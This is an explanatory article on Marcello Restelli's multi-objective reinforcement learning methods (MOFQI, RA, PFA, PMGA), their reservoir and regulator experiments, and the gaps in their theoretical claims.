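# Marcello Restelli's work on multi-objective reinforcement learning and Pareto frontiers

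## Competing objectives and the group's first methods

Marcello Restelli researches reinforcement learning at the Politecnico di Milano. In this part of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward. Most reinforcement learning assumes a single reward. Since 2011, Restelli and several co-authors have published methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with two or more conflicting rewards. Their test cases come from control engineering and often involve water reservoirs.

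### A reservoir with two jobs

In 2012 Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli, in *Tree-based Fitted Q-Iteration for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Problems*, described a simulated reservoir that has to limit floods along its shores and supply water for irrigation. At each step an operator decides how much water to release before a random inflow averaging 40 units arrives. The flood reward is zero while the level is 50 units or less, and drops by one for every unit above that. The irrigation reward is zero when the release covers a demand of 50 units, and drops by one for every unit short. An operator who cared only about floods would empty the reservoir at every step, while one who cared only about irrigation would release 50 units whenever there was enough water and keep the rest for drier times, which would raise the flood risk.

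The standard model of such a problem with one reward is a Markov decision process: a set of states (here, the volume in store), a set of actions (the release), probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the reward. A multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP, has a vector of rewards instead, one for each of q objectives. A policy π is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. Every policy then has q expected returns,

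Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵢᵗ rᵢ(t) ],  i = 1, …, q,

where rᵢ(t) is the reward for objective i at step t and the discount factor γᵢ makes later rewards count for less. (In the reservoir it is 1, so they count in full.)

Unlike single numbers, two return vectors often can't be ranked, because each may be better on a different objective. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the return vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto frontier. For the reservoir, the frontier is a curve from the flood-only policy to the irrigation-only policy.

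The usual shortcut is linear scalarisation, in which the agent maximises a weighted sum Σ λᵢJᵢ, with chosen non-negative weights λ₁, …, λ_q that add up to one. Because expectations are linear, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with reward Σ λᵢrᵢ, and any single-objective method can be used. If all the weights are positive, the best policy is Pareto-optimal, since a policy that dominated it would have a larger weighted sum.

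A point on the Pareto frontier does not always maximise a weighted sum of the objectives. Maximising such a sum amounts to pushing a straight line outwards across the space of returns until it is about to leave the achievable region. If the frontier bulges outwards everywhere (a convex frontier, in the papers' terminology), every point on it is the last point of contact for some choice of weights. If part of it dents inwards, the line stops at the points on either side of the dent, so no weights will find the compromises in that concave stretch.

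### Choosing before or after

Scalarisation also requires decision-makers to state their preferences before seeing which compromises are possible. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning through Continuous Pareto Manifold Approximation*, Parisi, Pirotta and Restelli (2016) contrast this "single-policy" approach with a "multiple-policy" one, which learns a set of compromises and leaves the choice until afterwards. They prefer the second because seeing how much of one objective must be given up to improve another can help decision-makers choose better. Single-policy methods are also unstable, since a small change in the weights can produce a very different policy. A good approximate frontier, on their account, lies close to the true one, spreads its points evenly and covers about the same range.

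The drawback is computing time, which they concede can rule out learning while a system is running. Castelletti and colleagues say that if a single-objective run is repeated for each set of weights, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Most of the group's work aims to reduce computing time.

Restelli did this work with two sets of coauthors. From 2011 to 2013 he wrote with Andrea Castelletti and Francesca Pianosi on water management. In 2014 he turned to policy gradients with Simone Parisi, Matteo Pirotta, Nicola Smacchia and Luca Bascetta, all five then at the Politecnico. The next year, *Multi–Objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation*, by Pirotta, Parisi and Restelli, introduced PMGA, which learns a continuous family of compromises in one run. The 2016 article is an extended version of that paper. Restelli is the last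 author of these papers from 2014 to 2016. Parisi is the first author in 2014 and 2016, by which time he was at the Technische Universität Darmstadt, and Pirotta is the first author in 2015.

### Weights as an input: MOFQI

Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli (2011), in *Multi-objective fitted Q-iteration*, presented the earliest of the methods, MOFQI. It extends fitted Q-iteration (FQI), a single-objective method that learns from a fixed set of past records and so suits a dam, where letting an agent experiment is undesirable. Each record holds a state x, an action u, the next state y and the reward r. FQI uses these records to estimate an action value Q(x, u), the expected return from taking action u in state x and acting well from then on. The first round regresses r on x and u. The second fits r plus the discounted value of the best action in y, as estimated in the first round. Each later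 round repeats this step with the previous round's estimates, and each round after the first extends the horizon by one step. FQI can use any regression method, and the group chose an ensemble of 100 randomised decision trees.

MOFQI adds the weights as an input. It copies each record k times, attaches a random weight vector λ to each copy and computes that copy's reward as the corresponding weighted sum. The trees learn Q(x, λ, u), and the policy for any λ takes the action with the highest value at that λ. The copies need no new experience, because each record already contains the reward on every objective and the weights don't affect how the water flows, but they do add computing time. On the simulated reservoir, Castelletti and colleagues found that MOFQI made up to twice the error of FQI with one copy per record, and about the same error with five. Since FQI has to start again for every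 set of weights, they concluded that MOFQI requires less computation for finding more than five points on the frontier. That figure is at most a rough guide, because it comes from comparing training set sizes at equal accuracy on one synthetic problem with two objectives.

The larger study used a real reservoir, Hoa Binh in northern Vietnam, which has about six billion cubic metres of active storage and a 1,920-megawatt power plant. The objectives were to generate hydropower and to control flooding downstream in Hanoi. The state was the amount of water in storage and the day of the year, and the action was the amount to release over the next 24 hours. The team combined river flows measured from 1957 to 1978 with a simulation model to produce 73,650 records, then tested the policies learned from them on the flows of 1995 to 2004.

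With seven copies per record and flood control weighted at least as heavily as power, MOFQI did worse than FQI on the training years but slightly to clearly better on the later years. Castelletti and colleagues read this as a benefit of learning many related tasks together, which makes it harder to overfit any one of them. With the weight mostly on power, MOFQI did worse than FQI. They attribute this to errors that accumulate over the 200 rounds of regression that power requires. A good power policy has to plan about 200 days ahead, because the water for the valuable months of April to June must come from the previous flood season, whereas flood control requires planning only about ten days ahead.

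Over the later years, the dam's actual operators averaged 0.292 on power and −0.129 on floods, where higher is better on both. One FQI policy, with a weight of 0.7 on power, scored 0.299 and −0.124, so it dominates the historical operation. MOFQI, which covers all weights in a single run, produced a policy for the same weights that scored 0.272 and −0.174, which the historical operation dominates.

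Two 2013 journal articles report the Hoa Binh work more favourably. In *Tree-based fitted Q-iteration for multi-objective Markov decision processes*, Pianosi, Castelletti and Restelli (2013) describe the MOFQI and FQI policies there as comparably efficient. In *A multiobjective reinforcement learning approach to water resources systems operation*, Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli (2013) also compare MOFQI with a method that fixes the form of the operating rule in advance and tunes its parameters by simulation. MOFQI did better when nobody knew what form a good rule should take, but it was slightly less accurate when the other method could use such knowledge.

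### Following the gradients: RA and PFA

The second line of work uses policy-gradient methods, which also start from a rule of chosen form, as in that last result. A vector of parameters θ defines the policy, and the agent adjusts θ directly without learning a value for every state and action. Value-based methods like MOFQI struggle with many state variables or continuous actions. Policy-gradient methods also let an engineer build existing knowledge of the task into the form of the policy.

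The gradient ∇Jᵢ(θ) is the direction in parameter space in which objective i rises fastest. The agent can estimate it without a model of the environment, from the identity

∇Jᵢ(θ) = E[ Rᵢ(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) ],

where τ is one simulated episode, Rᵢ(τ) its total discounted reward on objective i, and aₜ and sₜ the action and state at step t. In words, the agent makes the actions of high-scoring episodes more likely. The same batch of episodes serves for all q gradients, since only Rᵢ changes. In 2001 C. R. Shelton had used such gradients for several objectives in a doctoral thesis at MIT, and by the group's account nobody had followed it up when, in 2014, Parisi, Pirotta and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Approaches for Multi–Objective Sequential Decision Making*, proposed two algorithms.

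The Radial Algorithm (RA) takes a number p of compromises to look for and spreads p weight vectors evenly over the possible weights. All p searches start from the same parameters. At each step, search number j moves along its own mixture of the gradients,

θⱼ ← θⱼ + α Σᵢ λⱼᵢ ∇Jᵢ(θⱼ),

with a step size α and weights λⱼ that stay the same throughout. The searches fan out from the starting point like spokes, and each one stops when its combined gradient is close to zero. Even spacing of the weights is meant to give even spacing on the frontier, though nothing guarantees it.

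With two objectives, the Pareto-Following Algorithm (PFA) traces the frontier in a single sequence of policies. It first maximises objective 1 alone, which brings it to one end of the frontier, and then takes a step along the gradient of objective 2. That step usually leaves the frontier, so a correction phase brings the policy back, and the corrected policy becomes the next point. Step and correction alternate until objective 2 reaches its maximum. With three or more objectives, the frontier is a surface, so the sequence has to branch. From a point reached by improving objective i, PFA takes steps only along objectives i through q. The spacing between points depends on the step size and on the length of the gradient, which shrinks near an objective's maximum, so points crowd together there.

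For the correction PFA needs a direction that improves every objective at once. Far from the frontier there are plenty, because the gradients tend to agree. Closer in they pull apart and the range of such directions narrows. Parisi and colleagues pick one by solving a small quadratic programme at the current θ, for a number β and a direction l:

minimise −β + ½‖l‖²
subject to ∇Jᵢ(θ) · l ≥ β for i = 1, …, q.

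The product ∇Jᵢ(θ) · l is the rate at which objective i rises along l, so β is a lower bound on these rates. The programme maximises this bound, while the term ½‖l‖² stops l from growing without limit.

Setting β and l to zero always satisfies the constraints and gives the value zero. Suppose some direction v improved every objective at a rate of at least b > 0. Then a small multiple εv, with β = εb, would give −εb + ½ε²‖v‖², which is negative once ε is small enough, so zero would no longer be the minimum. Therefore, if the solution is zero, no direction improves all the objectives together, to first order. Pirotta and colleagues give an equivalent condition, which is that some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights that add up to one, is zero.

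Parisi and colleagues take a zero solution to mean that the policy is locally Pareto-optimal. Strictly, this condition is necessary but not sufficient. A policy at which every objective was at its worst would also have zero gradients, and so a zero solution. A gradient-ascent algorithm is unlikely to stop there, but it can stop at a flat spot or a saddle point.

### Can RA find a concave frontier?

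Later in 2014 the same five people published a sequel, and in it Parisi, Pirotta and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Approaches for Multi–Objective Sequential Decision Making: A Comparison*, state that RA and PFA "are able to identify concave frontiers". For RA this is hard to square with its own update rule. The weights are constants, so the weighted sum of the gradients is the gradient of the weighted sum:

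Σᵢ λᵢ ∇Jᵢ(θ) = ∇( Σᵢ λᵢ Jᵢ )(θ).

Each of RA's searches is therefore gradient ascent on a linear scalarisation, a method that misses the concave stretch of the frontier. For suitable weights, the combined gradient vanishes at a point in that stretch, but the point is a minimum of the weighted sum along the frontier, so a search that lands slightly to either side keeps moving away from it.

RA could still stop inside a dent in some cases. Gradient ascent finds local maxima, so RA could settle on a small outward bulge inside a larger dent, which a perfect optimiser of the weighted sum would skip. A search might also pass so close to the bottom of a dent that its gradient falls below the stopping threshold. Rescaling the objectives by fixed amounts, as the team did for the reservoir, only changes the weights. The natural gradient, which Parisi and colleagues used for RA in 2016, doesn't help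 either, because it multiplies the combined gradient by a positive definite matrix, which changes the path but not the stopping points. Dividing each gradient by its own length at every step would break the identity, but the sequel's test on a linear-quadratic regulator (a standard control problem) used the gradients unchanged.

The experiments don't support the claim either. Of its two test problems, the sequel describes the regulator's frontier as convex and judges the reservoir results against a reference frontier that comes from weighted sums. The claim more likely comes from the first paper of 2014, which concludes that its methods overcome the limitations of weighted sums. That paper includes a game called deep sea treasure, in which an agent on a grid trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. If policies are deterministic, the frontier is concave. But Parisi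 and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses at random between the two extreme policies beats all the deterministic ones in between, so the real frontier is a straight line. They showed that a stochastic policy can approach that line, not that their methods can find points on a concave part of a frontier. RA approached the line with only one of the sets of state features they tried. With the others it either failed to learn or put its solutions close to the two ends, as ascent on a weighted sum would, though poor features might also have caused this.

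The claim is sound in principle for PFA, because its quadratic programme in effect sets new weights at every point, and the correction stops wherever no change would improve all the objectives at once, whether or not that part of the frontier is concave. The claim has no apparent support for RA, and neither paper tests it on a truly concave frontier.

A weighted sum may miss less of the frontier than it seems to. In *Manifold-based Multi-objective Policy Search with Sample Reuse*, Parisi, Pirotta and Peters (2016) note that the frontier is convex when all stochastic policies are allowed, so a weighted sum misses little. But a policy of fixed form, such as the bell-curve distribution over releases that the group used for the reservoir, may not include the mixtures needed to make the frontier convex, so the frontier it can reach can still have concave sections.

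## The derivation of a continuous frontier

RA and PFA return separate policies, so a decision-maker who wants a policy between two of them has to restart the learning. PMGA learns a curve of policies at once. It relies on a geometric result that Harada and colleagues published in 2007. When a policy has more parameters than there are objectives, the locally Pareto-optimal policies form a smooth surface, at least locally, whose dimension is one less than the number of objectives. With two objectives, this surface is a curve. In the 2016 article, Parisi and colleagues also assume that every locally Pareto-optimal policy is globally Pareto-optimal.

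### From a number to a policy

PMGA describes the curve with a function φ, which takes a number t between 0 and 1 and returns policy parameters θ = φ(t). As t runs from 0 to 1, θ traces a curve in parameter space (the policy manifold) and the returns J(θ) trace a candidate frontier. The designer chooses the form of φ, and learning adjusts only ρ, a list of numbers that determines the shape of φ within that form.

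In the 2016 reservoir test with two objectives, the policy had six parameters. The first, a constant term in the average release, was

θ₁ = 66 − 16t + ρ₁ t(1 − t).

This equals 66 at t = 0 and 50 at t = 1 for any ρ₁, so ρ₁ only sets how far the curve bows in between. The other five parameters had the same form, each with its own ρ, so six numbers described infinitely many policies. Before PMGA's "single run", Parisi and colleagues ran one ordinary optimisation per objective to find the best policy for each alone, and they chose the end values to make the curve pass near those policies.

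The ends of the curve can also be left free. For the linear-quadratic regulator, one version of the map was θ₁ = −1/(1 + exp(ρ₁ + ρ₂t)), with a similar expression for θ₂. This form keeps both parameters between −1 and 0, which is necessary because the controlled system diverges outside that range.

### Scoring a whole curve

An indicator I scores a single point of the candidate frontier, and PMGA adds up the scores along the curve. With two objectives, the frontier's value is

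L(ρ) = ∫ I(J(φ(t))) ‖v(t)‖ dt,  where v(t) = DJ(θ) φ′(t).

Here φ′(t) is the rate at which the policy parameters change with t, and DJ(θ) is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the objectives. Their product v(t) is the velocity of the return vector, so ‖v(t)‖ dt is the length of a short piece of the frontier. Without this length factor, changing φ so that most values of t map to the best-scoring part of the frontier would raise L without changing the frontier. With three objectives, t is a pair of numbers, v is a matrix, and the area factor √det(vᵀv) replaces ‖v‖.

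PMGA improves the curve by gradient ascent on L. For two objectives, the general formula that Pirotta and colleagues derived reduces to

∂L/∂ρₖ = ∫ [ (∂I/∂ρₖ) ‖v‖ + I (v · ∂v/∂ρₖ)/‖v‖ ] dt.

The first term moves points of the curve to where they score better. The second changes the curve's length, stretching the frontier where the indicator is positive and shortening it where the indicator is negative. This second term causes most of the problems with indicators.

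It is also the reason why PMGA needs second derivatives. The velocity v already contains the gradients of J, so differentiating it brings in the Hessian Hᵢ, the matrix of second derivatives of Jᵢ:

∂vᵢ/∂ρₖ = (∂φ/∂ρₖ)ᵀ Hᵢ φ′(t) + ∇Jᵢ · ∂φ′/∂ρₖ.

Changing ρ shifts the curve onto slightly different policies, where the returns change with the parameters at slightly different rates, and the Hessian measures that difference.

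The formula divides by zero wherever the curve has no length. Parisi and colleagues ran into numerical problems when they started a three-objective regulator, with free ends, from ρ = 0, which maps every t to the same policy.

### Estimating the gradient

The designer knows φ, so its derivatives are exact. The returns, gradients and Hessians have to come from simulated episodes. For the Hessian, Parisi and colleagues use a formula from Furmston and Barber (2012), which follows from differentiating the policy-gradient identity once more:

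Hᵢ = E[ Rᵢ(τ) G(τ) ],  G(τ) = g gᵀ + ∇g,

where g is the sum of ∇ log π over the actions of episode τ, and ∇g is the matrix of its derivatives. As with the gradient, nobody needs a model of the environment, because its transition probabilities don't depend on θ.

Such estimates vary a lot from one batch of episodes to the next. A standard remedy is to subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from Rᵢ(τ). This leaves the expectation unchanged, because G averages to zero. Parisi and colleagues derive the baseline that minimises the variance, separately for each entry (m, n) of the matrix:

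b = E[ Rᵢ(τ) Gₘₙ(τ)² ] / E[ Gₘₙ(τ)² ].

Once the designer has chosen a policy form, φ, an indicator, a step size α and a starting ρ, PMGA repeats five steps:

1. Draw one or more values of t at random and compute the policy θ = φ(t) for each.
2. Run episodes with these policies, recording the states, the actions and the reward on every objective.
3. Estimate the returns, gradients and Hessians from these records.
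4. Put the estimates into the formula for ∂L/∂ρ, with an average over the sampled values of t in place of the integral.
5. Update ρ ← ρ + α∇L.

After the loop stops, any value of t gives a policy at no further learning cost.

### Choosing an indicator

The indicator has to reward approximate frontiers that are both close to the true frontier and wide. Hypervolume, the usual score in this field, does this, but Parisi and colleagues reject it for PMGA because it isn't differentiable and takes a lot of computation. Other common scores work only on finite sets of points or require knowing the true frontier. The group therefore built its own indicator from three simple components.

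The utopia indicator is the squared distance from a point to the utopia point, ‖J − p_U‖², and PMGA minimises it. The antiutopia indicator is the squared distance to the antiutopia point, ‖J − p_AU‖², which PMGA maximises. The Pareto norm builds on the earlier test for local Pareto-optimality. It is the squared length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients,

I_PN = min ‖Σ αᵢ∇Jᵢ(θ)‖²,  with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1,

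and PMGA minimises it. (The shortest average is also the direction l that PFA's quadratic programme finds.) Its derivative requires Hessians too, since it depends on the gradients at θ and not just on the returns.

A small example, not taken from the papers, shows that none of the three is enough alone. Suppose the true frontier is a quarter circle of radius 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1), bulging outwards, with utopia at (1, 1) and antiutopia at (0, 0). At angle a along the arc, the squared distance to utopia is 3 − 2(cos a + sin a), which falls from 1 at either end to 0.17 in the middle. The squared distance to antiutopia is always 1. The table compares the value L of the whole arc with that of its middle half, and includes two mixed indicators, explained below.

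| Indicator | Aim | Whole arc | Middle half | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia distance | minimise | 0.71 | 0.19 | middle half |
| Antiutopia distance | maximise | 1.57 | 0.79 | whole arc |
| Pareto norm | minimise | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Antiutopia × (1 − utopia) | maximise | 0.86 | 0.59 | whole arc |
| Antiutopia / utopia − 1 | maximise | 3.14 | 2.65 | whole arc |

With the utopia indicator, any added length increases the total that PMGA minimizes, so the curve shrinks towards a single point. Fixing the curve's endpoints prevents this. The straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is shorter than the arc, but it lies further from the utopia point, so its total of 0.94 is higher than the arc's.

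The antiutopia indicator spreads the curve but doesn't keep it on the frontier. A very poor policy with returns of (−3, −3) scores 18, while every point on the true frontier scores 1. The Pareto norm is zero at every Pareto-optimal policy, so a single optimal point scores as well as the whole frontier. In practice, the curve is always slightly off the frontier, and a shorter curve accumulates less error.

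In a supplement to the 2015 paper, Pirotta and colleagues tried to correct for length by dividing by a power of the frontier's length (or area, with three objectives). The power has to be tuned. With the utopia indicator on the quarter circle, the middle half still scores better than the whole arc after dividing by the length (0.24 against 0.45), but the whole arc scores slightly better after dividing by the length squared (0.29 against 0.31).

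The mixed indicators combine a term that spreads the curve with one that keeps it accurate. The 2015 paper multiplies the antiutopia distance by a penalty, 1 − λI_PN, and the 2016 article adds a version with the utopia distance in place of I_PN. If λ is too small, the curve spreads into dominated policies, and if it is too large, the curve stops short of the ends of the frontier. Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing an initial λ, then raising it if dominated policies appear or lowering it if the frontier is too narrow. Using the Pareto norm makes λ harder to tune because the norm's size depends on the units of the policy parameters and may differ greatly from that of the antiutopia distance.

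The other mixed indicator first appeared in the 2014 comparison by Parisi and colleagues:

I_β = β₁ (antiutopia distance / utopia distance) − β₂,

with both distances squared. If β₁ = β₂ = 1, it is positive exactly where a point lies closer to utopia than to antiutopia. In the example, that means beyond the straight line joining the two ends of the frontier. The arc lies on the positive side and scores zero at its ends, so the curve gains by spreading to the ends. If the achievable returns continue round the circle, going further would cost it, because the indicator turns negative there.

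This depends on putting the objectives on the same scale. In an example by Parisi and colleagues, one objective runs from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 10, and the frontier has endpoints at (1, 0) and (0, 10). With the same settings, these endpoints score −0.99 and 99, and a curve that omits the first one scores higher than the true frontier. The 2016 article therefore divides each return by the matching coordinate of the reference point before measuring the distance.

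The setting fails when the frontier is concave. An example is an arc of radius 1 around utopia, which has the same ends as the quarter circle but dents inwards. All of it except the two ends is closer to antiutopia than to utopia, so I_β is negative. The whole arc scores −0.86, its middle half −0.59 and a single point 0, so maximising I_β collapses the curve to a point. Parisi and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend changing β₁ and β₂ by trial and error.

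That may not be enough. With β₁ = 1, the middle of this arc scores above zero only if β₂ is below 0.17. But then the very poor policy at (−3, −3) also scores above zero, since its ratio of distances is 0.56, and extending the curve in that direction can raise its score. PFA's correction step does not, in principle, depend on the frontier's shape, so PMGA with I_β is worse than PFA in this respect.

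### What the group proved

The formula for the gradient of L is a theorem, given smooth returns and an integral that exists. So is the formula for the variance-minimising baseline. The third result is a bound on the number of episodes needed to estimate a Hessian. Suppose that rewards never exceed R in size, that the first and second derivatives of log π never exceed D and G, and that each episode has T steps. According to the theorem, every entry of the estimated Hessian is within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ if the number of episodes is at least

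N = (B²/2ε²) ln(2/δ),  with B = R T (T D² + G) γ^T/(1 − γ).

The last factor of B should be the largest possible sum of discounts, 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), which equals (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), but the 2015 paper, its supplement and the 2016 article all print γ^T in place of 1 − γ^T. As printed, the bound would require almost no episodes when episodes are very long. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, the values in the 2016 regulator tests, the error makes N too small by a factor of about 37,000. In the reservoir problem γ is 1, so the fraction is undefined and the sum is T.

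The proof has two smaller gaps. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, to one matrix entry at a time, whereas the theorem covers all entries at once. It also treats each sample as lying in a range of width B, although a sample can be anywhere from −B to B. For a policy with d parameters, allowing for both gives

N = (2B²/ε²) ln(d(d + 1)/δ),

with the corrected B. The wider range multiplies N by four. Covering all the entries costs less: with six parameters and δ = 0.05, it doesn't quite double N. The repaired theorem still has the usual form, in which halving the error takes four times as many episodes, but the dependence on episode length is steep. For long episodes N grows roughly as T⁴, because B contains T².

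More seriously, the theorem doesn't cover the policies the group used. A Gaussian policy can choose an action arbitrarily far from its average, and the derivatives of log π grow with that distance, so no finite D exists. The regulator's quadratic costs have no upper limit either. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli later relaxed the condition on policies in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019), which studied a class of "smoothing" policies for problems with one reward. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019) restates the definition as requiring the bounds to hold only on average over the actions in each state, a condition that Gaussian policies with fixed variance satisfy. Papini and colleagues used it to guarantee that learning steps don't make a policy worse, not to bound the error in PMGA's Hessians.

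### What remains unproved

Even a correct bound on the Hessian wouldn't bound the error in PMGA's steps. The formula for ∂L/∂ρ multiplies and divides estimates that come from the same episodes, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. The estimated gradient is therefore biased with finitely many episodes, even if each of those estimates is unbiased.

There is no proof that PMGA converges to the best ρ. Parisi and colleagues say that such an analysis would be hard or even impossible in general, because L is nonlinear and nonconcave, and that a simplified version would be "almost useless in real applications". Their step-size rule also hinders convergence because it divides by the length of the gradient. With a fixed setting, every update moves ρ the same distance, however close ρ is to the optimum, so the curve can stay near a solution but can't settle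 on it unless the steps are made smaller.

Parisi and colleagues also warn that the mixed indicators may not be consistent, depending on λ, β₁ and β₂. They call an indicator consistent if it meets two conditions. The true frontier must have a higher L than any other frontier, and if one frontier's points dominate all those of another, the first must have the higher L.

On the quarter circle, I_β can score another curve above the true frontier even with β₁ = β₂ = 1, the setting that seemed to work. The middle half of the arc scores 2.65, so a curve that follows it and then doubles back just inside it scores nearly twice that, about 5.3. The true frontier scores 3.14, even though half of the folded curve consists of dominated policies. Tuning can't remove the problem. If a continuous indicator is positive anywhere on the true frontier, a curve can fold back and forth there and raise L without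 limit. If it is positive nowhere on the frontier, a shorter piece scores at least as well as the whole. In practice, a simple φ, such as the reservoir's quadratic, protects PMGA by leaving little room for folds.

But a simple φ may also be unable to follow the true frontier, and no result bounds the approximation error. Parisi and colleagues leave that question open and expect polynomials to become inadequate as the numbers of objectives and policy parameters grow. In the paper on PMGA's successors, Parisi and colleagues add that designing the map might require deep knowledge of the problem.

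## The authors' simulated experiments

The evidence for PMGA comes from simulations, since nobody has proved that it converges or that its map can follow the true frontier. Restelli's group tested it on a linear-quadratic regulator with a known frontier and on the simulated reservoir, where the frontier is unknown.

The results use two scores, hypervolume and loss. Hypervolume is the area of return space (or the volume, with three objectives) that a frontier dominates, measured from a poor reference point, and higher is better. Loss is how far the frontier's best policy for each weighting of the objectives falls short of a reference frontier, averaged over a range of weights and divided by the reference frontier's range, so lower is better.

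### Indicators on the regulator

In the two-objective regulator, an agent pushes two coordinates from 10 towards zero. The first objective mainly penalises distance from zero on the first coordinate and effort on the second. The second objective swaps the two coordinates. An agent that optimises only one objective therefore pushes hard on one coordinate and gently on the other. The three-objective version adds a third coordinate.

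In the 2016 article, Parisi and colleagues could compare indicators without sampling noise because the returns, gradients and Hessians have exact formulas here. They tried maps with free ends and maps with fixed ends, which had to pass through the best policy for each single objective. In the table, "collapses" means the frontier shrank to a point, and "diverges" means it spread into dominated policies. The last two columns give scores for three objectives with fixed ends, where the reference frontier has a hypervolume of 0.7297.

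| Indicator | Two objectives, free ends | Two objectives, fixed ends | Three objectives, free ends | Hypervolume | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia distance | collapses | succeeds | collapses | 0.6252 | 0.0290 |
| Antiutopia distance | diverges | diverges from some starts | diverges | 0 | infinite |
| Pareto norm | collapses | succeeds | collapses | 0.7167 | 0.0190 |
| Antiutopia × (1 − λ Pareto norm) | succeeds | succeeds | fails | 0.7187 | 0.00053 |
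| Antiutopia × (1 − λ utopia) | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 0.7212 | 0.00050 |
| Ratio I_β | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | 0.7204 | 0.00051 |

Fixing the ends corrected the results for the utopia distance and the Pareto norm with two objectives but not with three. Two fixed policies hold both ends of a curve in place, but with three objectives the frontier is a surface, and fixing its three corners still lets its edges shrink inwards. The two scores can also disagree widely, as the Pareto norm's hypervolume is within 2% of the reference while its loss is nearly 40 times that of the best indicators.

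The best two indicators are practically tied. Parisi and colleagues estimated hypervolume from a million random points, which gives a sampling error of about 0.0005 for each figure, so the gap of 0.0008 could be sampling error. The ratio I_β converged in 15 iterations, compared with 33 for the other indicator, and the group used it on the reservoir problem.

The earlier evidence on the utopia distance is inconsistent. Pirotta and colleagues reported in the 2015 paper that it worked with two objectives and fixed ends, but they wrote in the supplement that it produced almost a straight line between the ends. The utopia distance succeeded in 2016, but with a different map and rescaled returns.

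### Fixed and free ends

The 2016 article also measured how many episodes PMGA needs on the two-objective regulator when it estimates everything from simulation. When the ends of the curve were fixed, the best setting used one random point on the curve and ten episodes per update, and came close to the true frontier after 560 episodes on average. When the ends were free, the best setting used five points per update and 50 episodes per point, and took 29,350 episodes. Using a single point per update with free ends never worked within the limit of 100,000 episodes.

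The free-ended runs took 52 times as many episodes as the fixed-end runs, even though their target was easier. They could stop at a loss below 0.001 and 99% of the reference hypervolume, while the fixed-end runs needed a loss below 0.0005 and more than 99.5% of the hypervolume. Most of the gap comes from the number of episodes per update. The fixed-end runs made about 56 updates of ten episodes each, while the free-ended runs made about 117 updates of 250 episodes each, with steps less than half as long. Parisi and colleagues explain that when the ends can't move, a correct estimate at one point is enough to move the whole curve in the right direction.

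The figure of 560 excludes the work of finding the ends of the frontier, which the team took from the literature. Tuning probably also helped keep it low. In a similar test in the 2015 paper, the best setting that Pirotta and colleagues reported took about 391 updates of 30 episodes each, or about 11,700 episodes.

### RA and PFA on the regulator

The 2014 comparison by Parisi and colleagues runs RA and PFA on the regulator, which the 2016 article does not, and PMGA performed worst of the three. With three objectives and exact gradients, PMGA returned dominated policies and had a loss of 0.0045, against 0.00041 for PFA and 0.00017 for RA. With two objectives, its loss was again the highest, at 0.00043, although all three losses were tiny.

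With estimated gradients, PMGA's three-objective loss fell to 0.00053. PFA's was 0.00026, and the paper prints only placeholders for RA. It is odd that noise helped, and the paper doesn't explain why. The map can't have caused the bad result with exact gradients, because the noisy runs apparently used the same map.

The indicator is a likelier cause. In 2014 the group used I_β with β₁ = β₂ = 1 and, going by the formula in the paper, did not rescale the returns. In 2016 they raised β₁ to 2.5, but the push outwards was weaker because they also divided each distance by its reference point, 195 for utopia and 360 for antiutopia (both are costs). This multiplies the ratio of squared distances by (195/360)², or 0.29, so a β₁ of 2.5 is equivalent to about 0.73 on the old scale. A weaker push agrees with the group's own advice to lower β₁ when a frontier is inaccurate.

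Even the improved loss of 0.0005 is three times what RA achieved in 2014, if the two papers averaged over similar weights. PMGA's advantage on this problem is that it needs fewer simulated steps. When Parisi and colleagues varied the number of points per update, PMGA reached a loss below 0.0005 with as few as 352,000 steps. They calculated that with the same number of steps, RA would have found only four policies and PFA 44. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that PMGA needs an initial search for the ends of the frontier.

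In the first 2014 paper, Parisi and colleagues tested RA and PFA on a grid game called deep sea treasure. The group never tried PMGA on it. PFA first learned the fastest policy, which steps straight down to the nearest treasure. That policy is deterministic, so every episode is the same and the gradient estimate carries no information. The team had to make the policy more random before PFA could move on, so it found few compromises near the fastest policy. RA didn't have this problem, but it was much slower and found fewer policies. The paper gives no loss or hypervolume for this game.

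### The reservoir

The 2016 article has the group's fullest comparison. It adds a third objective, hydropower, to flood control and irrigation. Hydropower output rises with both the water level and the release. The reference frontier is a strong benchmark but not the true frontier. It comes from stochastic dynamic programming, which uses a known model of the reservoir to solve the problem for 11 sets of weights when there are two objectives and 25 when there are three.

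Parisi and colleagues included two methods from other researchers alongside the group's own. Relative entropy policy search (REPS) handles only one objective, so they ran it once for each of 50 or 500 sets of weights. SMS-EMOA is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of policies and selects those that add most to the hypervolume. In the table, a rollout is one simulated episode used for learning, and all figures except MOFQI's are averages over ten trials.

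| Method | Hypervolume, two objectives | Loss | Rollouts | Hypervolume, three objectives | Loss | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMGA | 0.0620 | 0.0772 | 16,250 | 0.6701 | 0.0116 | 62,640 |
| PFA | 0.0601 | 0.0861 | 27,761 | 0.6521 | 0.0210 | 343,742 |
| SMS-EMOA | 0.0581 | 0.0884 | 149,825 | 0.6534 | 0.0235 | 507,211 |
| REPS | 0.0540 | 0.1181 | 37,525 | 0.6139 | 0.0235 | 187,565 |
| RA | 0.0480 | 0.1214 | 59,253 | 0.6510 | 0.0207 | 626,441 |
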